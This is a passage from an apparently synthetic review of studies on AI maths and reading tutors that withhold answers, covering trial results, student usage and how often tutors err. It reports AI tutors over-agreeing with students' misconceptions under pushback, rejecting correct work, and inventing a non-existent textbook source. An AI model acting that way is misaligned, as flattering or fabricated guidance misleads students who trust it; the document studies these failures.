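| NUMI, all students | Same software and solutions, no AI | About 0 |
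| GPT Tutor in Turkey | Textbook and notes | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| AI tutors of Northcutt and colleagues | Human tutors | −0.04 (could be chance) |

Tutored students gain the most when compared with students who did no practice. The gain is small or absent when the comparison students practised the same material and could look up how to do it, as in Tennessee and Turkey. The models improved a great deal between those two trials, from GPT-4 in 2023 to NUMI's tutor in 2026, but the result did not change by a comparable amount. But each NUMI student had only one session, and a term with the tutor might produce a larger gain.

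None of the rows isolates the effect of withholding answers, because no comparison group used the same AI but allowed it to give them. The only direct evidence that language-model tutors teach more with hints than with answers is still the comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base in Turkey, and a difference in the two tutors' accuracy may explain part of that result.

Northcutt and colleagues have some indirect evidence. Before their main study, they compared brief and detailed instructions for lesson planning and tutoring in 326 maths sessions with three models. The detailed tutoring instructions told the AI to have students attempt a problem before receiving hints, to lead them to their own mistakes and to ask for explanations. Students gained more on average when the tutoring instructions were brief. They gained 14.3 points with brief tutoring instructions and 12.1 with detailed ones when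 the lesson-planning instructions were brief, and 11.7 and 8.9 points when the lesson-planning instructions were detailed.

These results are too uncertain to rely on, because the groups had different mixtures of models and none of the tested differences was statistically reliable. With two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, students gained 3 to 5 points more under detailed instructions than under brief ones, but this difference could also be due to chance, and the groups took part at different times. The detailed instructions also contained advice about timing and the format of the exam, so even a clear result would not have shown the effect of hints alone.

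A platform like NUMI could run the missing comparison by adding a third group of students whose AI has the same solutions and explains them as soon as a student asks. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 students in each group, and NUMI had more than that in a single week.

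## Whether students use a tutor that will not give the answer

In most of the trials so far, researchers made sure that students had contact with a tutor. Northcutt and colleagues booked their participants for an hour of tutoring, and Eedi's platform opened a chat when a student got a question wrong. A school that buys a tutor that withholds answers can't count on this contact, because its students can ignore the tutor, guess again, ask a friend or open ChatGPT.

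### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were behind in maths and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, usually in groups of four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued their usual remedial work. In 14 of the 18 schools this included other maths software, but none of it had an AI tutor.

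On a standardised maths test that the district gives three times a year, the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others. The extra gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. The difference between the years could be chance too. The test also determines which exercises Khan Academy gives each student, so the practice may suit this test better than others. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state exam, which is not used to choose the exercises.

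The comparison grades had neither Khan Academy nor Khanmigo, so the trial measures the two together. To judge what the AI added, Oreopoulos and Low turned to a separate study by Eames and colleagues, which estimated how much students gain on the same test from an hour of Khan Academy without AI. The average was 0.0047 SD per hour, and it rose to 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee students averaged 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone should have produced a gain between

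10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD and 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD.

The actual gain of 0.08 SD falls within that range, so the scores give no reason to think that Khanmigo helped. They don't show that it was useless either, because the true gain in the second year could plausibly have been anything from almost zero to 0.16 SD. Eames and colleagues also found that weaker students gain less per hour, so a result near the top of the range is slightly better than expected for this group. Barshay (2026) reported in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything", but the trial can't establish that.

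The records of what students did are more informative than the scores. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 students. 96% of them sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised, and contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. These figures overstate how often students wrote their own messages, because they include clicks on suggested prompts such as "Help me check my answer". When students did contact Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

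| What students sent during exercises | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort messages, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Anything unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

In one exchange counted as reasoning, a student explained that an angle had to be 60 degrees because it was smaller than a right angle and the other options were all larger. The student then asked what "perpendicular" meant. In an off-topic exchange, a student asked for an essay on the history of pizza.

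The share of messages with a question or reasoning probably understates how much students were thinking. If a tutor asks for the side lengths of a rectangle, "10, 6" is a good reply, and the student may have worked hard to find it. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a tutor that teaches by asking questions invites replies like this. The 17% figure is more worrying, because in the remaining sessions with mistakes there was no conversation in which a student could have reasoned.

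### Khan's reading and the new Khanmigo

Sal Khan welcomed the trial, which Khan Academy did not help design or run. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the most important result is a gain of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full second year in the sessions, and that the lower figures understate the programme's effect. The 0.14 estimate adjusts for students who left the remedial sessions once their scores improved but stayed in the analysis. On average, students in the Khan Academy grades were in the sessions for 61% of the second year's terms. Dividing the unadjusted gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14.

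Khan describes this as a comparison of the students who stayed all year. Oreopoulos and Low avoided that comparison because, if the programme works, the students it helps most are the ones who leave. They instead assumed that students gained nothing from the programme during terms they did not attend. If some of the benefit lasted after students left, the true figure is below 0.14, whereas Khan suggests it might have been higher.

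Khan's point about the comparison group is stronger. Most of the students in that group were using other maths software, so Khan Academy had to beat what the district already had, and it did so for about $15 per student per year. But this supports Khan Academy's exercises, and Khan doesn't claim that the AI produced the gain. He accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo, and had earlier told Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, that it was a "non-event" for most of them.

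Khan Academy has since rebuilt the classroom version. According to Barshay, the new Khanmigo gives little more than a hint and some encouragement to students who ask for help before trying a problem. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem with the student. Khan also plans to count problems redone with Khanmigo's help towards the correct answers a student needs. All of Khan Academy's partner districts are due to use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

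One small piece of evidence suggests that opening the tutor automatically won't be enough to get students to use it. On 29 January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy changed the old Khanmigo to open its chat window soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, including after mistakes. An offer of help with a particular mistake may be harder to ignore than a window that opens on every page. But in the same district, NUMI's tutor stepped in after wrong answers, and Oreopoulos and colleagues found little benefit to students a week later.

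Giving credit for using the tutor is a stronger incentive, but it rewards students for finishing the conversation whether or not they think during it. Students who clicked through hints in older maths software had the same incentive.

### A university assistant that few students opened

The Tennessee students had time set aside for practice and a teacher in the room. University students mostly study on their own. The University of Maryland trial mentioned earlier, in which an AI tutor seemed to lower grades, shows how little they may use a tool their institution provides.

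Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They chose half the instructors at random to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

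In courses where only some sections had the assistant, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections that had it. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the comparison within courses, participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower in sections with the assistant. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

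These would be alarming results if many students had used the assistant. But only about 15% of the students with access ever did, and about 40% of those had a single session, according to passages of the paper that Bartanen quotes. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, then

loss per user = average loss ÷ share of students who used it = 0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD.

A loss of 2.5 SD would take an average student to below the 1st percentile. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD. The 15% covers all courses, and use was concentrated in one or two, so the share in the matched sections may have been different. But even if it was twice as high, each user would have lost more than 1.2 SD, many of them after a single session. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades.

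The assistant could have affected students who didn't use it through their instructors. An instructor who expects an assistant to answer questions may hold fewer discussions or set fewer quizzes, which would lower participation for the whole class. There is some evidence that giving teachers AI can affect students who don't use it. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes an experiment led by Alp Sungu of the Wharton School with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. In the spring of 2025, about ten weeks after some of the teachers received an AI assistant, their students found lessons less interesting and enjoyable than the other teachers' students did.

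That experiment supports the general idea, but it isn't closely comparable to the Maryland case. The Turkish teachers had the AI write lecture notes, assignments and exams, whereas the Maryland instructors were given a tool for their students. Average achievement in Turkey didn't change either. Scores fell only among students whose teachers had weaker results beforehand, and Sungu suspects these teachers used the AI's material without revising it.

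The assistant could also have encouraged students to use other AI. A link to an official chatbot on the course page may suggest that the instructor approves of AI in general, so students might have relied more on ChatGPT for their coursework. Any resulting losses would be an effect of introducing the assistant, but they wouldn't appear in its usage records.

The remaining possibility is that the two groups of instructors differed from the start. The researchers assigned instructors, not students, so the trial is effectively much smaller than its 2,379 students suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that average grades in sections of the same course typically vary by 0.4 SD between instructors because some mark more strictly or teach better. With eight instructors on each side, the two groups would differ by at least 0.37 SD about one time in 16, even if nobody used the assistant. Adding students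 to each class wouldn't help. Statistical tests can allow for differences between instructors, but they are less reliable with so few of them.

Chance differences between instructors seem the most likely explanation for much of the loss, because the other two explanations require a large effect from a tool that most people in the trial barely used. Bartanen goes further and says that one could reasonably dismiss the findings on the low usage alone. The university doesn't regard the trial as conclusive about the assistant. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the paper, told Inside Higher Ed that "we don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has put the wider launch on hold.

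The trial also provides almost no evidence about withholding answers, because only two instructors had the assistant in tutoring mode at the end of the term. But it shows that an AI tool can go unused even when it answers whatever students ask.

### Getting students to use a tutor, and to use it well

If students ignore an AI tutor, a school can assign someone to encourage them. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tried this in two American school districts with an AI platform that teaches children to read. One trial involved 174 children in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programmes, and the other 181 children in grades 1 to 3 during the school day. The schools were supposed to give every child at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some children, chosen at random, spent the sessions in small groups with a human tutor. These tutors talked with the children,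 kept them on task and fixed technical problems, but gave no reading lessons. In the second district, the tutors were middle-school students.

Without a tutor, only 61% of the children in the first district and 53% in the second ever used the platform, and average use was about two minutes a week in one and five in the other. Tutors added about one minute a week in the first district and more than four in the second, although the children with tutors spent up to half of each session talking instead of reading. These children also read 71% and 80% more stories, but the extra time over the whole trial was only 22 minutes in the first district and 98 in the second, and reading scores didn't improve.

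The trials therefore can't show whether encouragement would raise scores if it led to substantial use. They are also weak evidence about what children want. A six-year-old who never logs in during a scheduled session probably hasn't deliberately chosen to avoid AI. Children used the platform in an average of only four or five weeks out of 14 to 31, and use varied widely between sites, so many sessions may never have happened as planned.

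Teachers can have more effect on whether students use a tutor when they assign the work themselves. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths website where an AI tutor gives step-by-step help through text, speech and drawings. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access in 2025–26, and their teachers chose the problems. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is high for educational software. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common target.

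The students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar students who did less. The difference may only be because keener students solved more problems. As in Tennessee, the results suggest that teachers can get students to practise with software, but solving an assigned problem is different from asking an AI for help with it.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tried to separate the effect of using an assistant from the effect of using it well. Gallegos built an assistant on ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile, using materials from ten earlier semesters. In September 2025, before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails that introduced the assistant and encouraged them to use it. In November, before the final exam, about half of the students, chosen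 in a new random draw, received three emails advising them to treat the assistant as a tutor, go through problems step by step, ask for practice questions and feedback, and check its answers.

Both sets of emails raised the share of students who used the assistant by 11 percentage points, from about half. The encouragement had little effect on midterm grades (0.05 SD, which could be chance). The guidance raised final-exam grades by 0.22 SD, and the share who passed rose from 65% to about 77%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from questions that required written reasoning, where practice in working through problems would be expected to help. There was no detectable gain on multiple-choice questions.

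The contrast between the two results is less certain than the paper's title suggests. With about 300 students, the midterm result is compatible with a gain as large as 0.28 SD. The two effects differ by about 0.17 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The final exam also mattered more to students because it largely decided whether they could continue to the next stage of their degree, which may have made them more willing to follow advice.

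It is also unclear how the guidance worked. The share of students who said they used the assistant much like a tutor rose by 10 percentage points. If only those students had benefited, each would have gained about 2 SD, which is as implausible as the loss per user in Maryland. The measure is also odd, because 62% of the students without guidance said they used the assistant this way, while only 49% said they had used it at all. Most of the gain must have come from students who already used the assistant and began using it a little better, or from students who followed the study advice without it. Seeking practice questions and checking one's reasoning are good habits with a textbook too. Emails cost so little that a university might reasonably send the guidance anyway.

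The Chilean students could ignore the advice at any time, just as users of ChatGPT's study mode can switch back to direct answers. The Chilean result suggests that such optional guardrails can help if someone explains why and how to use them. Leaving the choice entirely to users seems less promising. In Maryland, 13 of the 15 instructors who had a tutoring mode available finished the term without it. They may have preferred direct answers or never changed the default. Either way, a withholding mode that someone has to switch on will reach few students. Forcing a restriction on students isn't automatically better, though, as Fischer and colleagues found when they made students in Berlin wait for a chatbot.

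### Do students dislike refusals, or do they rarely ask for help?

Students may have neglected Khanmigo because they wanted answers and gave up when it wouldn't provide them, or because they seldom ask any school software for help. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If refusals drive students away, the tutor should explain the step after a genuine attempt. If students seldom ask for help, a tutor that explains more will also go unused, and the school should focus on getting the tutor's help to students who don't ask for it.

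Barshay favours the first explanation, that many students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer and largely stopped using it when it replied with questions or hints. Some of the logged conversations fit this. One student asked for the answer, got another question about rows and columns, and told Khanmigo to just give it, saying there was no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. Pisan worried that refusing too often would drive students away in this way.

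But Oreopoulos and Low didn't test whether refusals caused students to leave, and some of their data are evidence against it. Requests for the answer were only part of the 12.6% of messages classed as low-effort. If students had gradually found Khanmigo useless, they should have had fewer conversations with it over the year, but students still in the sessions kept having about 2.6 a week between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026. This isn't decisive, because practice time rose over the same period, so students had fewer conversations per minute of work. Some may also have given up on Khanmigo in the first few weeks or in the previous year.

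Tools that don't refuse offer another way to compare the explanations.

| Tool and students | Response to a request for the answer | Share who ever used it |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee middle schools, 2025–26 | Hints and questions | 96% |
| Course assistant, University of Maryland, 2025 | Direct answers by default | About 15% |
| Course assistant, Chilean university, 2025, students without guidance emails | No reported rule against answering | 49% |
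| Any general AI tool, same Chilean students | Usually answers | 95% |

Khanmigo, which withholds answers, had by far the most users of the three tools that schools and universities supplied. The Tennessee students had it on the screen during a compulsory session, while the university students had to seek out the assistant in their own time. Whether students try a tool evidently depends far more on where and when they encounter it than on whether it gives answers, so Khanmigo's lead doesn't show that students prefer a tutor that withholds answers. Trying a tool once is also a much weaker measure of use than turning to it after a mistake.

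Almost all of the Chilean students in the last row used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for studying, so they were not avoiding help from software altogether. An official assistant has to compete with these tools, which students already know and which have no rule against doing the work for them. A tutor that refuses to answer may therefore lose more users at a university, where students can easily switch to a chatbot, than in a supervised session for 12-year-olds.

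Students in the Tennessee sessions probably avoided Khanmigo more because they were reluctant to ask for help than because they disliked its refusals, since in most sessions with a mistake they never asked it for help. Asking takes effort and means admitting confusion, while guessing again takes a second. Khan Academy's leaders have also found that students struggle to put their questions into words, as Oreopoulos and Low note. A student who doesn't know what went wrong may only be able to type "idk".

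A chatbot's design can still affect what students do. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) found, in a trial with 2,440 secondary students, that a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised course module completion by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0. However, completing a module isn't the same as asking for help.

None of these studies varied only whether the tutor refuses to give the answer. Khan Academy could do so by giving some students a version of Khanmigo that explains the solution after one honest attempt and others the current version, then counting how often each group returns to Khanmigo after making a mistake during a full term.

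## How a tutor's guidance goes wrong, and how often

A tutor that gets a problem wrong will mislead students who follow its hints, but a tutor that solves the problem correctly can also give misleading hints.

### Ways to mislead a student

The simplest failure is that the tutor has the wrong solution. Suppose a shop raises an £80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%, and a student asks how to find the final price. The tutor has wrongly worked out £80, so it asks what happens when a rise is followed by a cut of the same percentage. The student says they cancel out, and the tutor agrees. The price is £75, because the cut is 25% of £100.

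A tutor can misdiagnose a mistake even when it knows the answer. Say a student gives the mean of 4, 8 and 9 as 8, when it is 7. The tutor assumes the student picked the middle number, and asks how to find the mean using all three. The student replies that you add them and divide by three. The tutor praises this and suggests trying again. But the student had already used that method and got 8 by adding the numbers up to 24 instead of 21, and now gets 8 again.

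A correct hint may not fit the student's method. For example, a student completing the square has turned x² + 6x = 16 into x² + 6x + 9 = 25 and is nearly finished. The tutor then asks which two numbers multiply to −16 and add to 6. That question would help a student who was factorising, but it leads this one to rub out a correct line and start again.

Tutors also reject correct solutions that look unusual. To divide 3/4 by 1/8, a student rewrites 3/4 as 6/8 and reasons that six eighths contain one eighth six times. The tutor expects the student to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply, and asks where that step is, so the student decides that the correct answer, 6, must be wrong.

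A tutor that over-agrees may start out right. Suppose a student writes that a tree gets most of its dry mass from the soil, and the tutor asks what the leaves take in from the air. The student objects that the answer in the teacher's notes is soil. The tutor replies that the notes are a good guide and that soil does feed the tree. Most of the mass comes from carbon dioxide, but the tutor has now supported the student's wrong answer.

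Finally, a tutor can invent a source. A student writing about the French Revolution asks where to find bread prices for 1789, and the tutor names a textbook chapter that doesn't exist. Pisan's programming tutor also did this in tests, but the tests were too small to show how common it is.

### A right answer at the end of a flawed conversation

Most tests of AI in maths score only the final answer. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) also scored everything the model told the student on the way to it. They took college algebra problems from an older tutoring program, which supplied the correct solutions. People playing students worked through 30 problems with each of five OpenAI models, asking for nudges instead of the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 conversations and failed any that contained an error.

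| Model | Correct final answer | No error anywhere (average of two reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 75% |
| o1-mini | 87% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 62% |
| All five | 89% | 57% |

Reviewers noted several of the failures described above. In four cases, a model refused to accept a student's correct answer. Some models objected to differences in form, such as √4 instead of 2, or √4 + √3 instead of √3 + √4. In another four, the model dwelt on basics such as multiplication when the student needed a specific method of factorising.

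The same reviewers rated 90% of the conversations as high-quality tutoring, so a clear and encouraging conversation may still contain mistakes. This matters for studies that rely on such ratings, such as *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), which found that larger models came close to expert human tutors in rated quality.

The 57% is a rough figure. One reviewer found 22 of the 30 o1-preview conversations free of errors and the other only 15, and across all five models they must have disagreed on at least 18 conversations. The models are also old, and the best current ones can do much harder maths. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 answered 14% of the statics questions from an engineering exam set. They tested 13 newer models on 200 other statics problems, about the forces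 in the bars of a truss, the kind of framework that holds up roofs and bridges. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of them. But GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, solved only 64.5%, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### How small error rates add up

A conversation gives a tutor many chances to make a mistake. If each message is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then

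chance that all n messages are correct = pⁿ.

If each message independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that 20 messages are all correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 99.9% per message, that chance rises to 98%. Twenty independent messages would match Gupta and colleagues' overall result of 57% if each were about 97% accurate, a rate that would look respectable if reported message by message.

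The supervised LearnLM trial implies an accuracy of roughly 99.9% per message, though its count of errors was probably too low. At that accuracy, a student who has 30 conversations of 20 messages over a school term receives 600 messages, and the chance that all of them are correct is about 55%. Nearly half the students in a class would therefore receive at least one wrong message.

Real errors aren't independent, because a tutor that has misunderstood a problem will probably send several wrong messages in a row, while its other conversations go well. If 2% of the messages in 100 conversations of 20 messages each are wrong, there are 40 wrong messages. They would affect about 33 conversations if they were scattered at random, but only ten if they came in runs of four. The students in those ten would find it much harder to recover. A school therefore needs to know both how often messages are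 wrong and how the errors are distributed across conversations.

### Finding out what the student did

A tutor can calculate that the mean of 4, 8 and 9 is 7, but it can't tell from the answer alone why a student wrote 8. Suppose 60% of students who give this answer picked the middle number and 40% added wrongly. A tutor that always assumes the more common cause will misdiagnose 40% of them, however good it is at maths. To do better, it has to ask for the student's working and read it correctly.

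Earlier models were much worse at finding mistakes in student work than at solving problems. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o solved 90% of a set of school word problems. When it had to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, or say that there was none, it was right 37% of the time. Google's LearnLM 1.5 Pro scored 94% and 57% on the same two tasks.

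The published counts suggest that half of the 2,004 student solutions contained no mistake. If so, a program that always replied "no mistake" would have scored about 50%, and GPT-4o, which scored 37%, must have found fault with at least a quarter of the correct solutions.

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in five small open models. The models recognised 44% of correct answers when they read only a student's latest reply. When they read the whole conversation, that fell to 20%, because they became more likely to label any answer as wrong. The model that was best at telling right answers from wrong ones, Mistral-7B, was the worst at naming the misconception behind a mistake. Even the best model at naming the misconception, Qwen3.5-9B, chose the right one from a list of 55 only 54.5% of the time.

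A student's mistake can also lead a model to fail a problem it would otherwise solve. In Macina and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems on its own. When the conversation already contained a student's wrong answer, it reached the correct answer only 19% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 84% of the time. The two tests used different selections of problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

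A tutor that has noticed a mistake still has to tell the student where it is. For *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), people labelled 1,547 replies to students who had made mistakes in maths. Human tutors wrote some of the replies, and seven models, including GPT-4 and the much smaller Phi-3, wrote the rest. About 74% of the replies clearly recognised the mistake, but only 58% clearly showed where it was. Teams then built software to make the same judgements. The best entry agreed with the human labels on location 77% of the time, so a company can't rely on software alone to count its tutor's bad replies.

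*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,490 conversations about high-school science, maths and computing, more than half of which included images such as photographs of handwritten work. Experts wrote a checklist of requirements for each conversation. Models met 53% of the requirements about identifying a student's wrong steps and 42% of those about offering an alternative solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 55.65%. On Scale Labs' later *TutorBench* leaderboard, Muse Spark scored 68.55% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 56.62%.

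These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary schoolwork, because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%. A reply could also lose marks for lacking an example, as well as for being wrong. The scoring penalises withholding too. ChatGPT's study mode scored 46.94%, against 55.33% for GPT-5 without study mode, partly because study mode often stopped to ask a question before finishing its explanation. But some of its failures were real mistakes. In one case it called a student's flawed solution solid, while GPT-5 without study mode found the source of the error.

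Current models appear far better at finding mistakes, at least in tidy work. Apostolakis and colleagues inserted a single error into typed, numbered solutions to their truss problems and had a simulated student ask whether the work was correct. The 13 models found the error and named the right step 90.4% to 100% of the time. Every solution in this part of the test was wrong, so the results don't show how often the models would find fault with correct work. In the larger of the two sets, the error was always in step 1, so a program that always replied "wrong, at step 1" would have scored 100% on that set.

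In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash classify why students had answered wrongly or not at all in 100 moments from recordings of real online maths lessons. The options included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, the wrong choice of operation, and too little information to tell. Two trained people classified the same moments and then settled their disagreements.

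The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models' agreement with the settled human labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.76 to 0.78, so three models giving the same diagnosis may all be making the same mistake. They were especially prone to diagnosing a conceptual gap where people saw something else, as the tutor did when it explained the mean to a student who had only added wrongly.

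The people who labeled the cases also found this difficult, disagreeing on 29 of the 100 (kappa 0.59) before they discussed their labels. A model therefore matched the final labels about as well as one trained person matched another. The researchers also deliberately included many hard cases. But better reasoning may not solve the problem, because Gemini 3.6 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, did no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The transcript may not contain the cause of a mistake when the student has said only "um, eight?"

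### Agreeing with the student

Over-agreement, by contrast, arises because companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that this tendency to agree conflicts with tutoring, where a student sometimes needs to hear that a belief is wrong.

Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 misconceptions from six subjects, including physics, economics and biology. In each conversation, a simulated student stated the misconception, received a reply, then pushed back. The student might cite a teacher's notes, plead not to be told they were wrong, or defend the mistake with jargon from a more advanced topic, such as relativity in an introductory mechanics problem. They counted how often the tutor's next reply endorsed the misconception or substantially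 blurred the correction.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models have almost the same total but different weaknesses. A school would think Claude was much safer if it tested only with pleas for reassurance, and that the other model was much safer if it tested only with jargon.

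The totals depend on where one draws the line between a kind correction and over-agreement. GPT-5.2 and Claude both judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 passed every one of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 replies on which the two judges disagreed and found over-agreement in 520. They also found it in 10 of 98 replies that both judges had passed. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is closer to 23% than 14%, though a more lenient reader would put it lower.

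Over-agreement can also lead a tutor to reject correct work. In another part of their test, Apostolakis and colleagues gave each model a correct truss solution from a student who insisted it was wrong. The student said that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. These are the results for eight of the 13 models:

| Model | Solved the problem itself | Confirmed the student's correct work |
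|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

The clearest failures occur when a model rejects a student's correct solution to a problem the model itself had solved. Gemini 4 Argon did this on 1.6% of the problems it had solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash on half. The best models rarely make this error, but being good at the subject isn't enough to prevent it. GPT-5.6 Sol was the second-best solver of the 13 models but only seventh at accepting correct work.

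Pressure may not explain all of these rejections, because the researchers didn't test how often the models reject correct work when a student asks neutrally. A student who reports that the answer key disagrees has also given the tutor some evidence, and a human tutor might hesitate too. But the models could work out the exact answers to these problems, and they should have trusted the calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol also confirmed correct work 19 percentage points less often on problems written for the study than on textbook ones. If models defend familiar problems more firmly, students using a teacher's own worksheet would be more likely to have correct work rejected.

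Students can influence a tutor without arguing. According to Apostolakis and colleagues, *Check My Work?* (2025) showed that a user's suggested answer can shift a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

Training a tutor never to give way would create another problem, because sometimes the student is right. The student in Kasneci and Kasneci's test was always wrong, so a tutor that never gave way would have scored perfectly. The same tutor would have rejected the correct answers that students gave in Gupta and colleagues' study. A fair test needs to include students who are right when they disagree with the tutor.

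### When a hint hides the error

When an answer-giving chatbot gets a solution wrong, the student can check its final answer, but a withholding tutor gives no answer to check. In the shop example, the tutor only asks a misleading question, and the student concludes that the price is £80. If the answer key later shows £75, the student will probably blame their own reasoning, since they wrote every line of the solution.

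Other wrong hints never produce a wrong answer. The student who was completing the square may run out of time or decide that the method doesn't work. The student who misread 2 + 3x = 20 may reach the correct answer, x = 6, but come away with a false belief about adding 2x and 3x. Checking that answer against the key would then suggest that the tutoring had worked.

Some of this comes from the design of the hints. If a tutor like Pisan's points to the wrong part of a program without naming an error, the student has no definite claim to check and may search correct code for a long time. Withholding a ten-line solution also takes more messages, since a chatbot can give it in one but a tutor may need 20 to lead a student through it. The chatbot's solution can contain errors too, but the student can see all ten lines together and check the result.

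Withholding answers does offer some protection, because a student who has to do each step may notice that a hint doesn't work. If the tutor in the shop example had asked for the size of the price cut, the student would have found 25% of £100 and reached £75, even if the tutor had worked out a different answer. It is therefore safer for a tutor to ask students to calculate something than to ask them to agree with an idea.

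Little is known about how much wrong hints harm real students. Lee and colleagues considered it too risky to give tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis when teaching struggling children, so they simulated the students with copies of GPT-5-mini, each instructed to hold a particular misconception. Most of the tutors were small open models. After tutoring, the simulated students solved a new problem 80.8% of the time when the tutor had the wrong diagnosis, 76.6% when it had the right one, and 78.5% when it had none. These differences could be due to chance.

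Misdiagnosis appeared to do no harm, but the tutors may not have used the diagnosis they received. The simulated students may also have recovered too easily. GPT-5-mini can already use the correct method and is only simulating a student who can't, so almost any conversation about the problem might lead it back to that method. A child who has never understood the method can't return to it when a hint is wrong.

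## Checking guidance against something outside the model

A tutor can use its own model to check a hint before sending it, but a model that has misinterpreted a problem may make the same mistake again. An external check compares the guidance with something else, such as an answer key, a run of the student's program or a teacher's judgement. These checks are often good at showing that a line of maths or code is wrong, but most are much worse at showing whether the tutor is right about why the student wrote it.

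### Answer keys and lists of mistakes

In the shop example, a tutor with an answer key could have compared its own answer of £80 with the correct £75 before writing any hint. Many designers instead put the key into the model's instructions, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey and Kestin and colleagues at Harvard. This prevents many errors, but it isn't really a check, because nothing compares the finished hint with the key.

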